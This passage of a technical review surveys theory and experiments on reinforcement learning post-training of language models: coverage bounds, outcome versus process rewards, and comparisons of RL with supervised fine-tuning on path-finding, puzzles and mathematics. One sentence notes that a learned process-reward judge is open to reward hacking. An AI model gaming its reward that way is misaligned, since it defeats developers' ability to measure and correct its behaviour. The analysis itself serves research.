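The theory also assumes that the pre-training data contains good answers to the later tasks with reasonable probability, and that the prompts come from the same distribution in both phases. Its coverage measure compares complete texts, so it can understate coverage when a model reaches the right answer by a different route. The link to reinforcement learning is less certain than the link to Best-of-N, because nobody has established the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs.

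### Saving rewards without saving samples

A learner might avoid waiting for a lucky sample by using the scores of earlier answers to work out which untried ones look promising. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this can reduce the number of answers the learner has to score, but not the computation needed to find good ones. Their coverage coefficient is

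$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^\star$ is the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty. (The coverability coefficient from learning theory is different, since it describes an environment and a class of policies instead of a base model.) If $\pi^\star$ nearly always gives the correct ten-step solution and the base model gets each step right half the time, $C_{\text{seq}}$ is about 1,024.

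Foster and colleagues study policies that reweight the base model's answers using $d$ known features $\phi(x,y)$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The score of one answer is informative about every other answer with similar features, and an existing algorithm called XPO needs to score only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ answers to get within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, however poor the coverage.

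The number of answers the learner must draw from a model is another matter. Unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, in the worst case it has to draw a number of order

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{seq}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

provided there are enough features, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The proof uses a single prompt with one good answer to which the base model gives very little probability. The learner can search over values of $\theta$ for a policy that favours this answer, which takes exponentially many tries in the number of features. Otherwise it has to sample from the base model until the answer turns up.

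The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets close to both limits. It draws many answers from the base model and scores only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already scored. This would help most where scoring is slow or expensive, as with human judgement or formal verification of a proof. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, checking takes almost no compute and generating the rollout takes most of it, so the theorem limits how far developers can cut the part they most want to reduce.

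SpannerSampling filters the base model's answers as it generates them, and Foster and colleagues prove that this gives it an advantage over algorithms that explore only with policies of the form $\pi_\theta$. Under a standard complexity assumption, no such algorithm can be efficient in both scoring and computation. Changing the training loss to reward novelty doesn't remove this limit.

Exploring one token at a time can help much more. If $\pi^\star$ can also be written token by token in the same linear form, another algorithm needs an amount of computation that depends on the largest probability ratio for any single token. If each step of the ten-step solution is treated as one token, that ratio is 2 instead of 1,024. The algorithm must be able to restart from saved prefixes, but it doesn't need a reward for each step. The condition on $\pi^\star$ is also strong, because reweighting whole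 answers does not generally produce a policy of this form.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse something closer to the method that developers use. Their model generates an answer of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, with probabilities

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \propto \exp\big(\langle w, \phi(x, y_{1:i})\rangle\big).$$

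The feature map $\phi$ stays fixed and training changes only the weights $w$, as if a developer froze every layer of a network except the last. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer $y^*$. The margin assumption is that some $w^*$ of length 1 satisfies

$$\langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i})\rangle \;\ge\; \langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i-1}, y)\rangle + \gamma$$

for every position $i$ and every wrong token $y$, where the feature vectors have length at most 1. In other words, one set of weights can always score the correct next token above the alternatives by at least $\gamma$, as long as the earlier tokens are correct. The assumption extends the idea of a margin between two classes of points to sequences.

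The update is REINFORCE without a baseline. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the model learns nothing from wrong answers. The step size shrinks when the gradient is large, which keeps the number of updates from growing with answer length.

For each prompt, the learner first samples one answer from the current model. If that answer is wrong, it samples from an equal mixture of the base model and uniformly random tokens until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of at least $\alpha$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of answers the learner has to score to bring its expected error down to about $\varepsilon$ is

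$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The learner sees about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts and scores at least one answer to each. Only about $1/\gamma^2$ of those first answers fail, and each failure starts a search that takes about $1/\alpha$ more answers. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, there are 2,000 prompts and about 100 searches. For the ten-step solution, the total is about 2,300 scored answers if each step is right 90% of the time, 104,000 at 50% and a trillion at 10%.

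To find how many samples a whole set of prompts requires, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu rank the prompts by the probability the base model assigns to the right answer. The likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the value below which a share $\varepsilon$ of these probabilities fall. Bringing the error down to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ samples per search. If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random on the hardest 10% of prompts, getting the error well below 10% can take on the order of $k^N$ scored answers. With $k = 32$ possible tokens and answers of $N = 128$ tokens, $k^N$ has 193 digits.

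Better pre-training can't always prevent this. Supervised training on $n$ labelled examples reaches an error of about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ in this model. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for some problems, whichever supervised method produces a model of this kind, the model does no better than random guessing on every prompt it hasn't nearly solved, so it gives reinforcement learning no useful starting point there. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to outcome rewards and samples from the base model can do substantially better than theirs.

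Actual base models also have many prompts between these extremes, as the early successes of DeepSeek's base model on the AIME suggest.

The researchers looked for a barrier in real models by sampling 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and from the post-trained Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles over most of the range, but both models had quantiles of zero on the hardest problems. This fits the theory but isn't a very strict test of it, because a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 94% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. A large training run could easily find successes that occur at that rate.

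### Rewards for correct prefixes

A process reward removes the exponential cost in this model. After each token, the learner can ask whether the answer is correct so far. When its first answer is wrong, it builds a correct one from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the checker accepts one. The number of reward checks is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

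The 193-digit number falls to $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$, for the same reason that checking helped with the ten-step solution. If the base model already gives each correct next token a reasonable probability, that probability replaces $1/k$ and the search is even shorter. A model can have this kind of good coverage and still almost never produce a complete correct answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the difference on an artificial task with the same dimensions, where the prompts formed 32 clusters. After supervised training, the model gave the right answer a probability below $10^{-12}$ for four of the cluster centres. They then ran ordinary on-policy policy gradient for 4,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each. With outcome rewards, the average probability of a right answer on those four prompts stayed at zero and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, the average rose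 and the error kept falling. The failure with outcome rewards is unsurprising, because even if all 4.1 million rollouts had gone to one of those prompts, the initial chance of getting even one success would have been at most about four in a million.

The analysis leaves out several things that could make real training easier or harder. With fixed features, training on easy problems can't improve the network's internal representations in ways that would help with hard ones. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, but the model in the theory has to reproduce one exact sequence. The process reward in the theorem is always right, whereas a learned judge of partial solutions may reject a good but unusual step and is open to reward hacking. The theorem also assumes a clean margin, and the researchers leave open how to handle noisy answers and what it takes to learn a process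 reward.

### Raising and lowering a target's probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed coverage directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They chose a well-known film quotation about a box of chocolates as the target and made two versions of each of four Qwen models. They made the target more likely in one version, using SFT on a mixture of 20% target and 80% other film quotations, and trained the other to make it less likely. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for producing the exact quotation, reduced slightly for any extra text. The table gives the target's probability before and after reinforcement learning, measured with 10,000 samples.

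| Model | Target raised | Unmodified | Target lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every model that started above 3% learned the target, and every model that started at 0.00% failed. The unmodified Qwen3-8B was the largest model and never produced the quotation, so size did not make up for missing coverage. Within each row, the models differed only in their earlier fine-tuning, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between model families.

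Clay and colleagues describe a strict threshold and count the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but a long delay could also explain the results. In the earlier two-answer example, the policy gradient takes 34 units of training time to reach 50% from 3.52%, 218 units from 0.48% and 333 units from 0.31%. A model that starts at 0.48% spends 94% of its 218 units reaching 10%, because progress is slowest at the beginning. The unmodified Qwen2-7B also spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it improved quickly. A longer run might therefore have succeeded with Qwen3-1.7B, though real training differs from the two-answer example in many ways.

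The researchers next gave partial credit. For the quotation, they based the new reward on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The drawback of partial credit is that a near miss already earns most of the reward. When Qwen3-1.7B started with the target's probability raised, it produced the exact quotation less often with this reward than with the simple one.

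They repeated the test with a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The expression factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, and both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up a factorisation to subtracting the repeated pair, with more credit for the later ones. The table gives the share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 128 samples.

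| Reinforcement learning | Answer raised | Unmodified | Answer lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| Credit for milestones | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The middle column is good evidence that the type of reward can matter as much as coverage of complete answers. Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. But their successes started from 0.48% and 3.92%, which are low but not negligible, and every model that started at a measured 0.00% still finished at 0% with partial credit. A measured 0.00% doesn't rule out a small probability, since a target with 0.03% probability would go unseen in 10,000 samples about 5% of the time.

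The lowered model still learned a good deal about the AIME problem. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the credit for reaching all five milestones without the correct final answer. Answering 118, which counts $(0,0)$ twice, earns the same credit. The model may have relearned most of the method while the earlier training still suppressed the correct answer. The theory of process rewards would predict this, because credit for earlier steps can't help a model past a step it never takes.

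A single problem can't show whether the model learned a method it could use on other problems. The researchers report that the unmodified model combined partial steps into valid solutions different from those used to raise the answer's probability. They also designed the milestones by hand for this problem, which would be impractical for a training set of 50,000 problems.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

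Stopping pre-training early is a more natural way to vary coverage than planting or suppressing a target. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From early checkpoints, reinforcement learning alone often matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning alone used no written solutions.

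Some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. When successes are this rare, a run's early progress depends on a few lucky rollouts, which may explain the failures. On harder problems, the composition of the pre-training data affected the gains from reinforcement learning more than model size did. This suggests that developers can improve coverage more cheaply by adding relevant text than by training a larger model.

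Extra training between pre-training and reinforcement learning can help too. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compared agents that had only imitated demonstrations with agents that had also learned, without any reward, from the results of their own actions. After the same reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, the agents with early experience scored higher. Their lead grew during reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, and shrank in some other cases.

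## Why might trial and error find reasoning that copying examples misses?

Coverage limits what reinforcement learning can find, but within that limit a model can still come across solutions that nobody demonstrated. Several recent papers argue that this is why reinforcement learning often generalises better than SFT. Two of them study the problem of finding paths through graphs, where researchers know exactly which paths the examples leave out.

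### What a model copies from example paths

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible edge exists with probability 0.15. Every node is a token. The prompt gives a start and a target, and the model has to write a sequence of nodes that follows the edges from one to the other. For about 20% of the connected pairs, the model trained on ten example paths generated by random walk. The researchers kept the other pairs for testing.

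Their first theorem describes the model that fits the examples best. It assumes that the model chooses the next node by looking only at the target $i$ and the current node $j$, which the attention patterns of the trained models roughly support. The best-fitting model then goes to node $k$ with probability

$$\pi(k \mid i, j) = \frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}},$$

where $N_{i,j,k}$ is the number of times the examples go from $j$ to $k$ on the way to $i$. In other words, SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data.

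Suppose ten examples pass through node 4 on the way to node 9. Nine go to node 7 next and one goes to node 5. The model will choose node 7 in 90% of cases, even if both routes are equally good. If no example passes through node 4 on the way to node 9, the loss doesn't constrain what the model does in that situation. Other examples might show that node 4 leads to node 7 and node 7 leads to node 9, but the loss doesn't reward the model for combining those facts.

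The theorem somewhat overstates the problem because it treats every combination of target and current node as a separate table entry, whereas a transformer shares parameters between combinations. In a simplified transformer that Wang and colleagues also analyse, the score for a next node is the sum of one number for the edge and another for the target, so what the model learns about an edge on one route helps it on other routes.

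### New paths as new training data

The second theorem compares SFT with a policy gradient that gives a correct path a reward of 1 and an incorrect path a reward of 0. Without a baseline or a KL penalty, incorrect paths have zero weight, so the policy gradient has exactly the same loss as SFT on the correct paths the model has just generated. The advantage of reinforcement learning in this setting must therefore come from the data rather than the loss. A model that samples its own paths sometimes finds a correct one that the examples lacked, and then trains on it.

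The experimental results were consistent with this account. Further SFT on the original examples steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while policy gradient raised it. However, the experiments compared new data with old data as much as they compared two training methods. The paper's theorem implies that SFT would have matched policy gradient if it had used a fresh batch of the model's correct paths at every step.

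### Losing routes after reaching perfect accuracy

Policy gradient eventually found a correct path for every training pair, but it stopped producing other correct paths. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct correct paths in 100 samples for each pair, and by the end of training without a KL penalty there was only one. Test accuracy began to fall as the alternatives disappeared.

They prove that this narrowing continues, on average, even after the model stops making mistakes. If two next nodes are both correct and each has a probability of 50%, the model samples one, earns a reward of 1 and raises that node's probability. With a step size of 1, the split becomes 73% to 27%. From there, the average change in each logit is zero, so the model has no tendency to return to an even split, and the random changes accumulate until one node has nearly all the probability.

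GRPO would stop this drift, because a group of rollouts that are all correct produces no update. The model could still lose alternatives earlier in training, while it is making mistakes, as in the quadratic example.

A KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ prevents the collapse at some cost in accuracy. Wherever the trained model still gives a choice $k$ any probability, training settles at

$$\pi(k) \propto \pi_0(k)\, e^{s(k)/\lambda},$$

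where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $s(k)$ is the chance that an answer containing $k$ is correct. In the quadratic example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 68% for factoring, 27% for completing the square and 5% for guessing. Factoring stays 2.5 times as probable as completing the square, as in the base model, but the model still guesses one time in twenty. The penalty helps when the base model already spreads its probability sensibly. When the base model gives a good choice very little probability, the same penalty holds that choice back.

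Wang and colleagues saw both effects when they included pairs in reinforcement learning that were not in the SFT data. Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but forgot some of the old ones. A strong penalty kept it from learning the new pairs, and a very weak one (0.0001) gave the best balance.

### Q-learning and Blocksworld

Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each action instead of directly raising the probability of successful ones. Wang and colleagues used the model's logits as these estimates and trained each one towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value at the next node.

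With only an outcome reward, the method's accuracy fell almost to zero. The model's value estimates depend on the target and the current node, but not on how the model reached that node. A node gets the same estimate whether the model followed an edge to it or jumped there from an unconnected node, so the values can't distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

A process reward fixed this by adding 1 for reaching the target and subtracting 1 for each illegal step. The researchers prove that the logit of a next node then approaches 1 if the move is legal and the target is reachable from there, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. Every good move gets the same logit, so the model can still choose among them. Q-learning also worked on paths generated by an older copy of the model, and it reached higher test accuracy than policy gradient. But policy gradient was rewarded only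 for whole paths, so Q-learning's higher accuracy may be due as much to its more detailed reward as to the algorithm. The process reward also requires a rule for which steps are legal, and there is no simple rule of this kind for a language model writing a proof.

The researchers also checked a more familiar problem, the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, by turning it into a graph. Its nodes are the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks, and an edge joins two arrangements if a single move turns one into the other. After SFT on 50,000 paths, the model's weights represented the rare moves poorly, even though every move appeared in the data. Policy gradient improved the weights, and Q-learning recovered nearly all the moves. This is weaker evidence than an accuracy test would be, because the researchers trained on every pair of arrangements and measured the learned weights instead of success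 on new puzzles.

### Perfect solutions contain no dead ends

A worked solution usually leaves out the attempts that failed, so it may not teach a model what to do after a wrong turn. Wei and Kim (2026) study this in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, using a graph that starts at a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links that ends in a leaf, and each link has $L$ parallel edges. One leaf is the target, but the model can't tell from the prompt which branch leads to it, so it has to search.

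The pretrained model moves at random along the edges. SFT then trains it on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. These paths only move forwards, so the model learns to go forwards with near certainty, but its behaviour on the way back from a wrong leaf doesn't change.

The model does much worse after this training than before it. Suppose there are 15 branches of 15 links, each with 5 parallel edges. To get back past one link, the model has to choose correctly twice, with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. If it turns round, its new tendency to go forwards takes it all the way back to the leaf. The chance of getting past all 15 links in one go is about one in 7 trillion. The pretrained model would reach the target in about 50,000 steps, according to the standard formula for random walks.

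Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches the model to keep moving in its current direction, whether forwards or back. In the researchers' simulation of the same graph, the average search fell to 900 steps. They prove more generally that search time is proportional to $WK$ after RLVR, whereas after SFT it grows exponentially with the length of the branches, at least on the order of $W L^K$.

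The model learns this without rewards for individual steps, but it needs a penalty for long answers. A random walk on this graph always reaches the target eventually, so without the penalty every rollout would get the full reward and the model would learn nothing. The theorem assumes training uses the exact average gradient, so it doesn't show how many rollouts training would take.

The SFT model fails here because of the examples it is trained on. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RLVR model's own traces, which include its wrong turns, gives the same $WK$ search time. A simple tool that stops the model from taking the same edge twice in the same direction also closes most of the gap, reducing the SFT model's search time to order $WKL$. Cai and colleagues' puzzle experiments also suggest that a developer can teach backtracking with written examples, although the experiments used SFT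 only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

### When rollouts reveal what demonstrations hide

Other reasoning problems require a model to recombine steps it already knows. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the parts of a solution into skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, which decides which earlier result each step uses. If every demonstration uses the same skills in the same order, a model can reproduce them all without learning that the parts can be separated.

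The researchers show that SFT data can't settle the matter when it contains only some of the valid solutions. Two different accounts of how solutions work can agree on every demonstration and disagree about the rest. Rollouts can help to distinguish them under two conditions. The model must sometimes produce the revealing combination of steps, and rollouts that contain it must succeed more often than those that don't. If $q$ is the share of rollouts that contain the combination, $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates and $V$ is the overall success rate, its share among successful rollouts is higher than $q$ by

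$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{V}.$$

For example, suppose a combination appears in 10% of rollouts, and the model succeeds 50% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. The overall success rate is 23%, and the combination appears in about 22% of the successes, more than double its 10% share of all rollouts. If the model never produces the combination, $q$ is zero and reinforcement learning can't add it. The coverage condition therefore applies to parts of a solution as well as to complete answers.

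The formula reinforces both useful steps and habits that merely accompany success. If a model tends to write "therefore" in its better answers, reinforcement learning will make the word more common.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on string puzzles with 24 skills, each of which transforms text in a fixed way. They first trained a model with SFT on puzzles that combine three skills, and it solved 4.8% of puzzles with new combinations of four. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final string. The model solved 14.8% of the four-skill puzzles after 300 steps on single skills, and 42.6% after the same number of steps on three-skill puzzles.

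The model therefore learned more from practising combinations than from practising the parts. It also did best on new combinations when SFT and reinforcement learning had no combinations in common. But SFT needed to cover every skill. When it left out four of the 24, accuracy on new three-skill puzzles after reinforcement learning fell from 55% to 36%.

These results show that reinforcement learning improved on what SFT had achieved, but they don't show that other training couldn't have done the same. In the comparison on four-skill puzzles, the SFT baseline got no further training, while the other models were trained for another 300 steps. A stricter test would have continued SFT on new correct solutions that the model generated itself.

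### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper, argues that this kind of difference explains the value of reinforcement learning in training on human preferences, where people choose between two answers. In offline training, a developer trains the model directly on those choices. In online training, the developer first trains a reward model on the choices, then uses it to score new answers from the model being trained.

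Online training's advantage is surprising because the reward model learns only from the same choices, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about what people prefer. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the policy and reward model can represent the same preferences.

In practice, online training did better than offline training in these experiments. A 1.4-billion-parameter model summarised text, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with ones written by people. The model won 26.2% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning and 49.7% after a round of offline training. A second offline round raised this to 52.2%, while an online round in its place raised it to 59.3%. Every round used the same loss function and the same human choices.

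The paper's explanation is that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a procedure for writing one, so a network can learn the rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that do well under some simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

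The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test rewarded word overlap with a hidden reference summary, and predicting that overlap is as hard as writing the summary. Online training did not improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after. These tests are unusually direct, but they cover one type of task and small models.

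RLVR has a clearer source of new information. An answer key or test suite contains facts that may be missing from the demonstrations, and each scored rollout gives the model a little of that information. As with Sudoku, a developer can often supply a reliable checker for a problem without knowing how to solve it.

### SFT memorises, RL generalises?

The best-known experimental evidence for the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts both text and images, on two tasks, then tested it with different rules or images. In the first, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model followed directions through real streets.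 It trained on compass directions such as "north" and was tested on relative ones such as "left".

Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of compute. The table gives the percentage of successes, except for navigation with new direction words, where it gives the percentage of correct individual steps.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
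|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new suit colours | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, and further SFT made every one worse. But a loss of navigational ability alone can't explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, because a model guessing among a handful of directions would score higher than 1.3%. The SFT model probably kept answering with the compass words. That is a real failure to generalise, but it concerns the form of the answer more than the reasoning behind it.

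The reinforcement learning setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Accuracy on the card game's new rules rose by 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking, and by 5.99 points with ten rounds and the same compute. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes, which would fit Wei and Kim's account of backtracking.

SFT was also necessary. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model, every run failed because the checker couldn't score the model's long, unstructured answers. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a checkpoint that had gone through too much SFT.

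Later papers dispute how far the slogan applies. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' SFT data had no long chains of reasoning, and that many other comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities instead of whether it gains new ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that there is a gap in models that work with images and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT data.

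### Giving SFT the same data

A fair comparison should give SFT as many solutions as reinforcement learning sees. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, raised the model's average score on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8.

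When SFT used one correct solution per problem, it did about as well on mathematics but worse on general reasoning. Models generalised better when trained on solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning than on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% reinforcement learning solutions and 30% Qwen3-14B solutions worked better still.

The researchers then gave SFT more data. When it had as many correct solutions for each problem as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000 in total, SFT did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of rollouts, made SFT as good as reinforcement learning or slightly better. The best mixture, with 90% of the solutions from the trained model, did better than reinforcement learning.

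Larger datasets may help because they include rarer methods. An AI model labelled 138 solution methods in the training data, most of them uncommon. As the number of solutions per problem grew from one to eight, more of the rare methods appeared often enough for models to learn them, and the trained models used them more often on other subjects.

Some of the original gap again reflects the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the SFT model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, well below chance, while the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7%. On a planning test, SFT on solutions from the trained model scored 58.0%, compared with 50.1% for reinforcement learning.

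Hou and colleagues also offer a theory in which reinforcement learning gives every correct method the same probability, while SFT generalises only to methods that are common enough in its data. This result differs from Wang and colleagues' proof that alternatives disappear because Hou and colleagues analyse a single step of an exact average gradient from a starting point where all methods are equal. Their analysis leaves out the initial differences between methods and the sampling noise found in real training, either of which can give one method an advantage.

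Most of the successful SFT data in this experiment came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can learn from what exploration has found, as Wei and Kim also prove, but not that a developer could have skipped the exploration. The missing comparison would repeatedly fine-tune the base model on its own latest correct answers, with the same number of rollouts as reinforcement learning. The closest evidence so far comes from *DeepSeekMath*, where online fine-tuning of this kind did worse than GRPO.

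### Learning from failed attempts

GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which training on successes alone does only indirectly. The table compares raising the probability of a correct answer with lowering the probability of a wrong one in the quadratic example, after a single rollout with a step size of 1.

| Update | Factoring | Completing the square | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
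| Raise factoring after a success | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Lower guessing after a failure | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both updates make a correct answer more likely. But making factoring more likely takes probability from completing the square, which is also correct. Making guessing less likely leaves completing the square about as likely as before, because a failure counts only against the approach the model tried.

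Averaged over many rollouts, the two kinds of update would have the same effect, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. This may be why Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on a model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. The updates differ in small samples, where a correct method can lose probability just because the model didn't happen to sample it. An update that only lowers the probability of failures also stops once no failures remain, so it avoids the random drift that eliminates alternatives in Wang and colleagues' model.

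Methods other than reinforcement learning can also use failures. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes negative-aware fine-tuning, which trains on a model's incorrect answers through an implicit model of what to avoid. Hou and colleagues trained on incorrect solutions as if they were correct. They suggest that this helped because a solution with the wrong final answer can still contain many good steps. GRPO with an outcome reward would lower the probability of those steps.

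Failures are most informative when the model has a plausible alternative. On a hard problem, the only feedback may be that all 16 of the model's attempts were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, and a method that lowered the probability of all 16 answers would mostly shift it to other answers that were already likely. If the correct answer starts with almost no probability, ruling out wrong ones a few at a time hardly brings the model closer to finding it.

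## Do models trained by reinforcement learning take more varied reasoning paths?

A model can learn a new method through trial and error and still end up using fewer methods overall. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled hundreds of answers per problem from public models and counted how many were substantially different. RLVR reduced the number of distinct solutions, while SFT on a stronger model's reasoning increased it. Other researchers have found that activity inside models becomes more varied after reinforcement learning, or that final answers are more varied than after SFT. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured and where their SFT data came from.

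### Counting distinct solutions

Matsutani and colleagues compared a base model, the same model after RLVR, the same model after SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and that SFT model after further reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model generated 256 answers to every problem in three competition mathematics datasets, at a temperature of 0.6.

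The researchers compared each pair of answers using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. They then merged the most similar answers into groups, stopping when the average similarity between groups fell below 60. Each remaining group counted as one distinct trajectory. They grouped correct and incorrect answers separately.

RLVR sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong trajectories, whether it started from the base model or the SFT model. It also reduced the number of distinct correct ones, which may help explain why base models sometimes catch up with RLVR models when both get many attempts. SFT added correct trajectories but left many wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on programming problems. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning works well because SFT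 adds correct solutions and reinforcement learning then removes wrong ones.

The drop in correct trajectories after RLVR is better evidence than the rise after SFT, because the counts depend on accuracy. A model with 20 correct answers out of 256 can have at most 20 correct trajectories, so training that makes a model more accurate can raise the count without making its methods more varied. RLVR generally made the models more accurate and still lowered the count. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. It had more correct trajectories after RLVR, possibly because the base model solved few problems and so had few correct answers to group. A fairer test would draw the same number of correct answers from each model before counting.

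Text similarity is also a rough proxy for using the same method. Two answers can both complete the square in different words, and an answer that factors the equation instead can share much of their notation. The pattern on the 2024 AIME was the same with another similarity score and other thresholds, but all of these measures compared the wording of the answers. Most models could also write up to 16,000 tokens, while the two smaller base models and their RLVR versions were limited to 4,096.

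### Fewer kinds of step

A second analysis looked at individual steps. The researchers split the answers into sentences, converted each into a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped the vectors from all four models into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster became a node in a graph, with an edge between two nodes if a model moved directly from one to the other.

For each problem, they ranked the nodes by how often a model visited them. The frequency $X$ fell roughly exponentially with the rank $R$:

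$$X(R) \propto 10^{-\beta R}.$$

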